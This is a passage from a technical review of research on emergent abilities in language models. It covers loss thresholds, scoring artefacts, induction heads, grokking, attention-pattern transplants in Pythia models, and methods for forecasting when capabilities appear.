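Some tasks stay at chance level even under continuous metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested copies saved about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch. All the models used the same mixture of English and Chinese text, the same tokenizer and the same architecture, so the comparison is much better controlled than the one between the LaMDA models.

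The team plotted scores on 12 sets of questions against training loss instead of model size. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for longer scored about as well as a larger one with the same loss. On eight of the sets, scores improved from the beginning. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. On these, every model did no better than guessing until its loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then scores began to climb.

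To rule out a scoring effect, Du and colleagues scored the two exams by a continuous measure, the probability that the model gave to the correct option. This too began to improve only when loss fell to about 2.2. They also used the Brier score, on which lower is better, and found that it can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Only a score below 0.75 shows knowledge, and the models got there only after their loss fell past the same threshold.

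The same reasoning weakens the LaMDA result. Du and colleagues calculated the score that guessing would get on each of the four rescored tasks and concluded that only the largest LaMDA model had beaten it. They had to infer how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the scores, so this conclusion is less certain than their own results. If they are right, a smooth curve hid the point at which LaMDA began to do better than guessing.

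Du and colleagues go on to redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher training loss and present in models with lower loss. Combined with the scaling law, this gives the model size at which an ability should appear. If the ability begins at loss η, the size is

N = c / (η − constant)^(1/α)

for a fixed amount of training text. More text lowers the loss at any given size, so smaller models reach the threshold. This would explain why LLaMA, a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta trained on more text, could beat the largest GPT-3 on MMLU.

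The study found a bend in the curve. After the threshold, scores rise gradually as the loss falls, so "emergent" here means that the early results don't predict the improvement, not that the improvement is fast. The study used continuous metrics only for the two exams. It marked the mathematics problems by exact match, so the p^L argument still applies to them. The question format probably doesn't explain why the exams behave differently, since a reading test in a similar format improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the cause is difficulty. An average over all the questions could also hide an easier group that began to improve sooner, and *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking for this before claiming emergence.

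The 2.2 figure depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens, so it does not apply to other developers' models. Loss also does not always determine what a model can do. Berti and colleagues cite later work by Elhady and others in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly on abilities of this kind.

### Success rates too small for ordinary tests

On tasks where a guess is almost never right, such as writing a program, researchers can measure very weak abilities by letting a model try many times. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had each model answer the same question repeatedly until an answer passed, up to a limit of 100,000 tries. If the first success comes on the 20,000th try, the estimated success rate is 1 in 20,000. Their models ranged from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters.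 The small ones, which would have scored zero on an ordinary test, succeeded about once in 100,000 tries, and the success rate rose steadily with model size. This supports Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about small tests, though the evidence comes from models that one team trained for the purpose.

Hu and colleagues then asked whether success rates follow the curve that the scaling law implies:

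success rate = exp(−(c / N)^α)

where c now also absorbs the length of the answer. Under this law, every tenfold increase in size multiplies the negative logarithm of the success rate by the same factor. If the factor is 0.4, for instance, a task that starts at 0.001% goes to 1%, then 16%, 48% and 74%. That looks like a leap on an ordinary graph, but a researcher who had measured the first two values could have worked out the rest. Results on a set of programming problems and two BIG-bench tasks fitted the law well enough for the team to predict the largest model's scores from the smaller ones, a method that belongs with the other attempts at forecasting.

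The team also tested eight BIG-bench tasks in which the solved examples in the prompt follow patterns that are rare in ordinary text, so the model has to learn the pattern from the prompt. Five of these tasks did not follow the law, because the improvement from each increase in size grew as the models got larger. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 tries, which left too few data points to judge.

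This acceleration is a problem for the idea that emergence comes from tasks with many steps. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step follows the scaling law, the whole chain improves at the law's pace or slower. The easy steps improve quickly at first, and then the hardest step limits the chain. Multiplying the steps' success rates can make a raw score look abrupt, but it can't make the score improve faster than the law predicts.

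Hu and colleagues suggest that a large model contains several internal mechanisms for the same task. If the task succeeds whenever the best mechanism does, one that is poor in small models but improves faster with scale will eventually become the best, and progress will speed up. A formula with two such mechanisms fitted the data better than the plain law, but this is expected because it has more adjustable numbers. They describe their test of the idea as superficial. Each task had only 20 questions, and every model was less than a fiftieth the size of the largest GPT-3.

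Even the accelerating curves were smooth, so a researcher who measures ability finely and finds no sudden break can still underestimate how well the next model will perform by assuming that the scaling law will hold.

### How far each conclusion reaches

Under the p^L argument, a jump in a score does not prove that the model's ability jumped. Some readers drew much broader conclusions from it. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from the university where the three researchers worked, told readers not to worry about stumbling on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at every kind of task). It quoted Schaeffer as saying that "we should be able to see it coming". The researchers' paper does not support this. It states that nothing in it should be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only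 that some published examples appear to be mirages. PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla were closed to outsiders at the time, so the researchers could not rescore those models' answers.

The derivation also assumes that loss on the particular task falls smoothly, which is in dispute. The scaling law describes only the average loss over all text. In Wei's reply, the assumption seems to fail on a task that required models to write words in the phonetic alphabet, where the loss curve itself bent sharply at a certain scale. The choice of scoring rule cannot explain that bend, because the loss was measured without applying one.

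Wei also shows tasks that jump under metrics with partial credit, but these are weaker evidence because a metric can give partial credit without being proportional to the error rate. Another much-cited jump is based on BLEU, a common measure of translation quality. BLEU counts matching runs of one to four words and multiplies the results together, so a translation with no matching four-word run can score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that a small change in the error rate could cause a large change in BLEU.

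Newer work has produced evidence on both sides. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang (2025) of more than 5,000 entries on public leaderboards, which found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. But the models came from many developers who trained them differently, and if each family jumped at a different size, the average would look gradual. Gu and colleagues (2025) did find a sharp transition when they mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large body of web text. Models below a certain size, or trained on too small a share of biographies, learned almost none of the facts, and the transition was visible in the loss.

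A single curve can also mislead because developers usually train one model at each size. Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained at least 200 small models per size on counting and addition, changing only the seed, the random starting point of a training run. Near the size at which an ability appeared, the runs split into one group that succeeded and one that failed. The share of successful runs rose smoothly with size, but a developer with one run at each size would have seen a jump or a gentle slope depending on luck. In a related experiment on MMLU, the split remained when they scored the models by a continuous loss.

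*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. To test a particular jump, one can rescore the same outputs with a continuous metric, compare the result with the score for guessing, and use enough questions to tell 0.1% from zero. If the jump disappears, the scoring produced it; otherwise, the explanation must lie in the model or its training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports cases in which the probability of the correct token itself rises sharply during training.

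## What changes inside a model when an ability appears

Some jumps in performance remain when the scoring rule changes, and researchers look inside the network to explain them. Most compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, from before and after an ability appears. Wei and colleagues instead compared finished models of different sizes. The two comparisons are related because, if larger models learn a skill sooner, a large model may have the skill when training ends while a small one does not.

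Many of these studies concern attention heads. Most large language models are transformers, networks that process text in layers and build up a list of numbers at each token. An attention head is a component that adds information from earlier tokens to the current token's list. It gives each earlier token a weight, which sets how much that token contributes, and the weights add up to one. Each layer usually has several heads. Before training, a head spreads its weight almost evenly across the tokens, but after training it may put nearly all of it on one.

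### How two heads continue a repeated string

Suppose a model reads the tokens K, 7, Q, 3, K, 7 and has to predict the next one. The string seems to be repeating, so Q is a good guess. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers make this prediction:

1. The first head gives its weight to the token immediately before the current one. Each token then carries a record of its predecessor, so Q carries the information that it came after a 7.
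2. At the final 7, the second head gives most weight to tokens whose record shows that they came after a 7. It picks out Q and raises Q's probability.

The second head is called an induction head. The pair also works on random tokens, so it applies a general rule rather than relying on memorised phrases.

Olsson and colleagues, at Anthropic, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text in the prompt, as the loss at the 50th token of a passage minus the loss at the 500th. The difference was less than 0.15 until the models had read about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it had reached about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gave the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gave the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window. The training loss curve also showed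 a visible bump then, so the change must have affected a large share of predictions.

The researchers also compared the model's predictions before and after the window on the opening of a Harry Potter novel. The model got better at predicting the last part of "The Dursleys", a name that occurs several times. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head would cause both changes.

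This timing could still be a coincidence, so Olsson and colleagues altered the models to test the link. One-layer models, which cannot pass a record from one head to a later one, never developed much in-context learning. When the team changed the architecture to give each head direct access to the preceding token, one-layer models did develop it, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. Deleting the induction heads from small attention-only models removed almost all of their in-context learning.

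The team had no deletion results for its full-scale models, and only about 15 checkpoints of each, so the evidence for those models is only correlational. Something more general, such as learning to pass information between layers, could have produced both the heads and the improvement.

### Gradual progress beneath a sudden rise

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reports this in a transformer with about 400,000 parameters. One of its tasks was division modulo 97, a form of clock arithmetic in which numbers wrap round after 96. The researchers represented each number as an arbitrary symbol and trained the network on half of all possible problems. It got nearly all of those right within 1,000 training steps. On the other half, its accuracy improved very little until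 about 100,000 steps and approached 100% only near a million.

The p^L argument cannot explain this rise, because each answer is a single token. A smoother score for the answers would not remove it either. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar experiment in which the loss on unseen sums also stayed high and then fell suddenly.

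Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and worked out how the finished network did it. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding two rotations. For a number a, it computes the sine and cosine of wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets the frequency. It then combines the two inputs using a school identity:

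cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it scores every possible answer c by adding up terms of the form

cos(w(a + b − c))

for five different values of k. At the right answer all five cosines equal 1. At wrong answers they are out of step and partly cancel. When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network's output, performance fell to chance. When they removed all the other frequencies, the loss fell by 70%.

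Knowing the method, they could go back to the earlier checkpoints and measure how far each had got. One measure, restricted loss, keeps only the five frequencies and so shows how well the circular method works by itself. Another, excluded loss, removes those frequencies and shows how well the network does on its training sums without them. Training fell into three phases, counted in epochs (passes through the training set):

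- **Memorisation, up to epoch 1,400.** The network learned its training sums by heart and did not use the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** Restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose, so the network was moving from memory to the circular method. Its ordinary loss stayed flat on both old and new sums.
- **Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** The network lost its memorised answers, and accuracy on new sums shot up.

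Weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks the parameters, caused the cleanup. The circular method needs smaller parameters than the memorised answers, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks in this experiment never grokked.

The sudden rise therefore came after thousands of epochs of steady internal progress. Boaz Barak's *Emergent abilities and grokking* describes a similar result for another task, where the error dropped abruptly but the weights on the relevant inputs grew more gradually. Restricted loss would have been little use as a warning, however, because calculating it requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the rise would come.

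Grokking also depends on the training set-up. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it in models trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in models trained on arithmetic. When Nanda and colleagues supplied more training sums, the delay between solving those sums and solving new ones disappeared, though the loss on both still fell sharply. Late improvement and abrupt improvement can therefore have different causes.

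Language models rarely see the same text many times, so it is less clear what grokking would mean for them. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in models with 35 to 130 million parameters. They tested whether each model preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. On five points of grammar, the models reached 80% accuracy sooner on examples whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text. A comparison with 1,000 random divisions of the examples makes chance an unlikely explanation. But phrases that appear in the training text probably also contain more common words, which could make those examples easier.

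### The moment of emergence in Pythia models

The most direct evidence about language models comes from Pythia, a family of public models with checkpoints from throughout training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. Each model had 154 checkpoints spanning 143,000 training steps.

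In the main task, the prompt contained a string followed by the same string without its last token, which the model had to supply. The researchers counted the ability as present once the model ranked the right token as most probable. All ten models at 160 million and 410 million parameters acquired the ability, but some smaller models never did. Larger models also acquired it earlier on average. Among models of the same size, the training step at which the ability appeared varied widely across random seeds.

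The probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Probability can exaggerate a jump because it depends exponentially on the loss. If the loss on a token fell steadily from 8 to 0, the token's probability would still be below 2% at the halfway point. Even so, going from a very low probability to a high one between two checkpoints requires a large drop in the loss. Most checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so "abrupt" here means within about 0.7% of training.

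To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns from the first checkpoint with the ability into the last checkpoint without it. They gave both models the same prompt, then replaced one head's attention pattern in the earlier model with that of the same head in the later model, leaving everything else unchanged, and measured how much the right token's probability rose. After testing the heads one by one, they copied the patterns of the 16 most effective heads together, which closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints. The earlier model could already do the rest of the computation, but its heads were not attending to the right tokens.

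In the string task, one of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to copy, much like the pair that Olsson and colleagues described. The transplant also worked on three other tasks:

- completing a word that had appeared earlier in the prompt
- giving the next number in a numbered list
- working out who receives something in a sentence about Mary and John

In the last of these, the key head put much of its attention weight on John before the jump and moved most of it to Mary afterwards.

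The researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they then used to test them, which favours a good result. When they compared two prompts from the string task in the 410-million-parameter models, about 6 of the 16 heads were the same on average. That is far more than chance would give, but it means the models did not use one fixed set of heads for the task. The jump also came at different steps for different prompts, so a score averaged over many prompts would rise more gradually than the score on any single prompt.

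### What makes a pattern hard to find

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues invented tasks for which they knew it. In one, the model reads 16 random bits and must output 16 new ones. Each new bit is the parity of three particular input bits, meaning it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The model has to learn which three input bits determine each output bit.

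Parity leaves little room for partial progress, because knowing only two of the three bits gives no information about the answer. The loss on each output bit stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. At one drop that the researchers examined closely, two heads switched from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on the right three inputs. When the researchers added a bias that steered every head towards the right inputs, the model learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. This suggests that finding the inputs was harder than calculating their parity.

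Difficulty depended on the length of the input and on how many of its bits affected the output. With 8 input bits, the models learned every version. With 16, they struggled when about half the bits mattered. With 32, they learned almost nothing within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one bit or on all of them. A rough explanation is the number of possible patterns. There are 560 ways to choose 3 inputs from 16, 12,870 ways to choose 8 from 16, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 from 32.

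Longer inputs alone can delay the appearance of an ability. In a second task, each cell in a row of coloured cells depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. This pattern is simple, but longer rows multiplied the time models spent making no progress, and with rows of 512 cells they made none in 10,000 steps. With the helpful bias, the delay was about 100 steps at every length. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, reached a related result mathematically. In their simplified transformer, the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length quadruples the time.

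More attention heads improved results on both invented tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the pattern separately, so a model with more heads is more likely to find it soon. That would help to explain why larger models acquire abilities earlier, and it would mean that the delay depends partly on the model's design. MLP-Mixer, a network that mixes information between positions without attention, learned the parity task about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the coloured cells.

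### One size, two kinds of model

If models acquire an ability at random times, models of the same size can differ completely in that ability when training stops. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports this result in the experiments mentioned earlier, where small models that differed only in their seed split into successes and failures, a bimodal pattern. In the addition task, the models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers.

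Averaging scores over random seeds hides the split between models that succeed and models that fail. Suppose that successful models score 90% and failed ones 0%, and that the share of models that succeed at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score rises steadily from 9% to 81%, even though every model scores either 0% or 90%. The most common score jumps from 0% to 90% once more than half of the models succeed.

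There was still a real threshold, since no model succeeded without at least three layers, or at least two heads in each layer. Some models at that threshold already did very well, but most failed. A model may therefore be able to learn a skill at a much smaller size than the one where a graph of single runs shows a jump.

Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took finished Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values 80 times, and trained each copy further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, copies of the model with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All the copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or higher. The group near zero had failed to answer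 in the required format, so the experiment is much stronger evidence about learning how to answer multiple-choice questions than about the knowledge MMLU is meant to test. The ordinary training loss of the 80 copies formed a single cluster and did not reveal the split.

Baherwani and colleagues argue that attention patterns explain these results because larger models find the patterns sooner, so more of them have the ability by the end of training. This fits Pythia well but the addition experiment less well, because Zhao and colleagues trained those models until they had stopped improving on their training data. Some of the failed runs had probably settled on a different solution and would not have succeeded with more training.

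A grammar experiment in the same paper shows how this can happen. The training sentences fit two rules for turning a statement into a question: the correct English rule, based on sentence structure, and a shortcut based on word order. Models with three layers applied neither rule consistently and scored about 70% on sentences where the two rules gave different results. With six layers, most models consistently applied the correct rule and scored 100%, while some consistently applied the shortcut and scored 0%.

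### Phase transitions in the physicist's sense

Researchers often call such jumps phase transitions, by analogy with melting ice. In physics, the term applies only when a curve has a true break as the system becomes infinitely large. Barez and colleagues use the term for any qualitative shift, and point out that a model's behaviour and its internal mechanisms need not change at the same time or at the same speed.

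Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, tested the strict meaning. They trained small versions of BERT, a transformer that fills in hidden words, on fixed collections of text of different sizes, then checked whether any attention head linked each word to the word it depends on grammatically. Such heads appeared over a narrow range of collection sizes. The amount of data can therefore produce a jump, separately from the length of training.

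The three researchers then analysed a simplified attention model mathematically. When the number of examples and the number of dimensions grow together in a fixed ratio, the error has a genuine break at a critical value of that ratio. If the data contain several features of different strengths, the heads learn them one at a time, strongest first. The derivation relies on an assumption from statistical physics that is unproved for this case, although simulations agree with it.

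How attention heads calculate their weights can affect whether the loss falls smoothly or discontinuously. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) analyses heads that learn to copy the previous token. With the standard softmax formula, the loss dropped discontinuously at a training-set size of about 300, but with a simpler, linear formula it fell smoothly.

Some reported transitions are less convincing than others. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Counts of correct words and other word statistics changed abruptly at one point in training, while the loss curve showed nothing unusual. But a word is correct only if every letter in it is right, so all-or-nothing scoring could account for part of the change.

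### How many jumps add up to a smooth loss

As mentioned earlier, many abrupt gains can in theory add up to a smooth loss. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, derive this step by step. They assume that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first. They also assume that the share of predictions that need the k-th skill follows a power law:

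p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

Let the average loss on predictions that need a given skill be b before the model learns the skill and a afterwards. A model with the first n skills then has an overall loss of

L = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of predictions that need a skill the model still lacks. Replacing the sum with an integral gives a total proportional to n^−α, so

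L − a ∝ n^−α

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, so the loss above the floor a falls as N^−α. This is the scaling law, with a as its constant term.

No single step is visible because each skill affects so few predictions. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of 0.083 for Pythia. With that value, the most common skill would affect about 8% of predictions and the thousandth most common about one in 22,000.

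The model also predicts that if a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, the exponent for the amount of data should be α/(α + 1), which is always smaller than α, the exponent for parameters. Kaplan and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.076, which implies about 0.071 for data, but they found 0.095. Fitted exponents vary with the experiment, so this mismatch does not refute the model, but it is evidence against the simplest version.

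Michaud and colleagues built an artificial example in which their assumptions hold. A network had to solve 500 parity problems, some of which came up much more often than others. It learned each problem abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, and the total loss followed a power law. This proves that the mechanism can work. To see whether language models work this way, they examined the loss of Pythia models on individual tokens. On some tokens the loss fell at one model size, but on most it fell at several.

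Michaud and colleagues interpret the second kind as predictions that draw on several skills. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, because enough small steps can imitate any smooth curve. The sharp drops are also uncertain, because there was only one model at each size and a drop could be due to that model's random seed. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

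The power law of frequencies has some independent support. The researchers grouped 10,000 predictions by which parameters they depended on, and the group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24. The theory predicts −1.08, which is within the measurement's margin of error of at least 0.2. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that the frequencies of board positions in games played by the program AlphaZero also follow a power law. Neither finding shows that the skills arrive all at once.

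### From small models to the frontier

The largest model in the transplant experiments had 410 million parameters, and the largest GPT-3 has more than 400 times as many. Baherwani and colleagues describe their tasks as relatively elementary and leave open whether the results carry over to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. Their invented tasks are even narrower, because the right pattern depends only on position, whereas an induction head has to find a different place in every text.

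Complex abilities could appear suddenly or gradually. Writing a working program presumably requires many mechanisms, which a model may acquire at different times. If the program fails whenever one of them is missing, the ability appears when the model acquires the last one, and the jump could be sharp. If each mechanism instead makes some programs easier to write, the success rate rises in many small steps and looks smooth. The experiments on copying and parity do not show which is more common.

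None of these studies traces a complex ability of a frontier model, such as GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3, to particular attention heads. Doing so would be difficult because researchers would need to train a very expensive model several times with different random seeds, save closely spaced checkpoints, and follow the model through post-training, which the experiments on Pythia and on small arithmetic networks leave out.

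## Forecasting jumps from smaller models

An ability that appears abruptly can still be predictable. Induction heads form abruptly, for example, but *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) uses an earlier change inside the same network to forecast when they will appear. In a blind test on ten new training runs of an unfamiliar design, the heads appeared within the forecast interval every time. The method needs a training run that is already under way, so it cannot produce a forecast for a larger model whose training has not started. Gradual improvement can also surprise forecasters, as the accelerating success rates that Hu and colleagues measured would have done.

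Loss was forecast more accurately than ability in Delphi, a family of open models trained with one recipe and different amounts of compute. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, Delphi's developers predicted the largest model's final loss to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than that model needed. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted an ordinary curve to the smaller models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The curve gave about 14% for the largest model, which scored 25.9%.

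### From compute to loss to score

The usual way to forecast a test score has two steps. The first is a scaling law from training compute C to loss, often the loss on the test's correct answers rather than on general text:

task loss = a / C^α + constant

The second is an S-shaped curve from loss to score:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(k × (task loss − m)))

where m is the loss at which the score reaches one half and k sets how steep the curve is. Researchers fit both curves to existing models and then put in the compute they plan to use. According to Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Meta forecast its Llama 3 model's multiple-choice scores in this way.

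A small error in the first step can become a large one in the second. Suppose a score rises from 10% to 90% as the task loss falls from 1.2 to 1.0. In the middle of that range, a forecast loss that is 2% too high lowers the forecast score by about 12 points.

The second step fails if every available model scores at chance, because nothing then shows where the curve starts to rise. The Delphi developers had this problem, so they fitted the second step to other developers' models. That works only if models with the same loss have the same abilities, which isn't always true.

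Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, skip the intermediate loss and fit the score directly:

−ln(score) = A / C^α

The Apple team used the law that Hu and colleagues tested, but with compute in place of model size. They fitted it to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2 percentage points, though it was 5.6 points on GSM8K. But they fitted the law only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, so developers cannot use it to predict when an ability will first appear.

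In a well-known success, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models with a thousandth of the compute. The same restriction applies here, since smaller models could already solve some of those problems. Even then, performance on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale while the average improved smoothly.

### Moving the threshold by fine-tuning

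Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast an ability while every available model was still at chance. They fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on examples of the task. A fine-tuned model starts to beat chance at a higher loss than a model that only sees a few examples in its prompt, so the ability appears in weaker models. The more fine-tuning examples the researchers used, the further this threshold moved.

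They describe the score as flat until the pre-training loss L falls below a threshold E, and then rising in a straight line:

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^r + s

where k, r and s are fitted numbers. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which the ability should appear without fine-tuning.

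The team fitted this to partly trained copies of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, then checked the forecasts against the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests they tried (MMLU, GSM8K, a test of common sense and a test of grammar), the forecast fell within 0.1 of the true threshold. The researchers then left out the later copies to see how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU and GSM8K, it worked with about a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared. On the other two tests, it needed about half.

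Counting any error in loss below 0.1 as a success is generous. With the compute exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues measured, cutting a loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes about 2.8 times as much compute. A forecast could therefore count as a success even if it misplaces the threshold by a factor of compute about as large as the one it extrapolates over.

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that nobody has been able to check. Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16% of APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The team estimated that the ability to solve these problems would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion.

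The method needs training examples of the task, and the researchers suspect it will work less well for agents, which must combine many skills. To forecast a dangerous ability this way, a developer would have to train that ability into small models. It is also unclear whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or just brings out an ability that was already there.

### Inferring a few factors from many public models

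Most model families come in only three to five sizes, too few to show the shape of a scaling curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, therefore combined 77 public base models from 21 families. They took each model's scores on standard tests and applied principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated scores with a few weighted sums. Three of these sums accounted for about 97% of the variation between models. The first, which reflected a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%, and the other two mainly reflected reasoning and programming.

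Within a family, the factors rise in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, but some families get more ability from the same compute than others. To forecast the score on a harder task, Ruan and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to the factors S₁, S₂ and S₃:

score = h / (1 + exp(−(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + b)))

where h is a ceiling and the other letters are fitted weights.

The team fitted the curve to 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. On four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including word unscrambling and questions in Persian, performance followed a smooth curve and the forecasts were accurate. Forecasts from training compute alone were much worse. The team published its formulas in May 2024 and later checked them on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The formulas still worked well. The same approach accurately forecast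 GPT-4's scores on two tests of agents, using data only from models weaker than GPT-3.5.

These forecasts start from the stronger model's scores on other tests, so the model must already exist. To forecast a planned model's score, a developer would first have to forecast the three factors from compute, which adds another source of error. Some of the weaker models also scored slightly above chance, so this is an easier problem than the one Snell and colleagues attempted.

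In the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the main factor is largely a stand-in for model size. Kearns found that a statistical model that treats size and ability separately gave better predictions on tests left out of the fit.

*Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026) applies a similar idea to recent systems. Ranking six systems by a simple average of their public capability scores gave the same order as ranking them by their best results over repeated rounds of physical tasks. The sample is small, and predicting an order is easier than predicting a score.

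### The probability of the wrong answers

Rylan Schaeffer, who led the "mirage" paper, later worked with another team on why multiple-choice scores are so hard to forecast. Their paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), follows individual questions through each step of the scoring, using five model families and 12 benchmarks.

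The calculation begins with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. On a set of school science questions, the correlation between this probability and training compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The next step divides this probability by the total probability of all the listed options. After that, only about 40% of the questions had such a strong correlation. Converting the result to right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

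Even a perfect forecast of the probability a model gives the correct option would not be enough to predict whether it answers a multiple-choice question correctly, because that also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If one wrong option gets all of it, the model answers incorrectly.

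Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem, because a shift in probability between two wrong options matters only if one of them rivals the correct answer. A forecaster would need to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together with compute, which suggests such predictions might be possible. But for any given probability of the right option, the probabilities of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude. The team left forecasting to future work, so their proposal has no record of success, even over small increases in scale. They also found that the Brier score, which the "mirage" paper had used to smooth out jumps, did not restore predictability.

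### How often scores follow a simple law

The successful forecasts of emergent abilities cover only a few tasks. Lourie and colleagues looked at 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that 18 improved predictably as the loss fell, which is the 39% mentioned earlier. The other 28 fell into five groups:

- performance got worse as the loss fell
- performance changed direction along the way
- performance improved, but with a lot of noise
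- there was no clear trend
- performance stayed flat and then rose steeply

An S-shaped curve can describe the last group, so forecasts need not be limited to the 39% of tasks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes a more flexible method, a neural network that forecasts accuracy from a model's earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped law.

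Some failures depend on which text researchers use to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On a test called HellaSwag, both groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on computer code, the C4 models seemed to do much better at the same loss. On another test, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training collection looked better.

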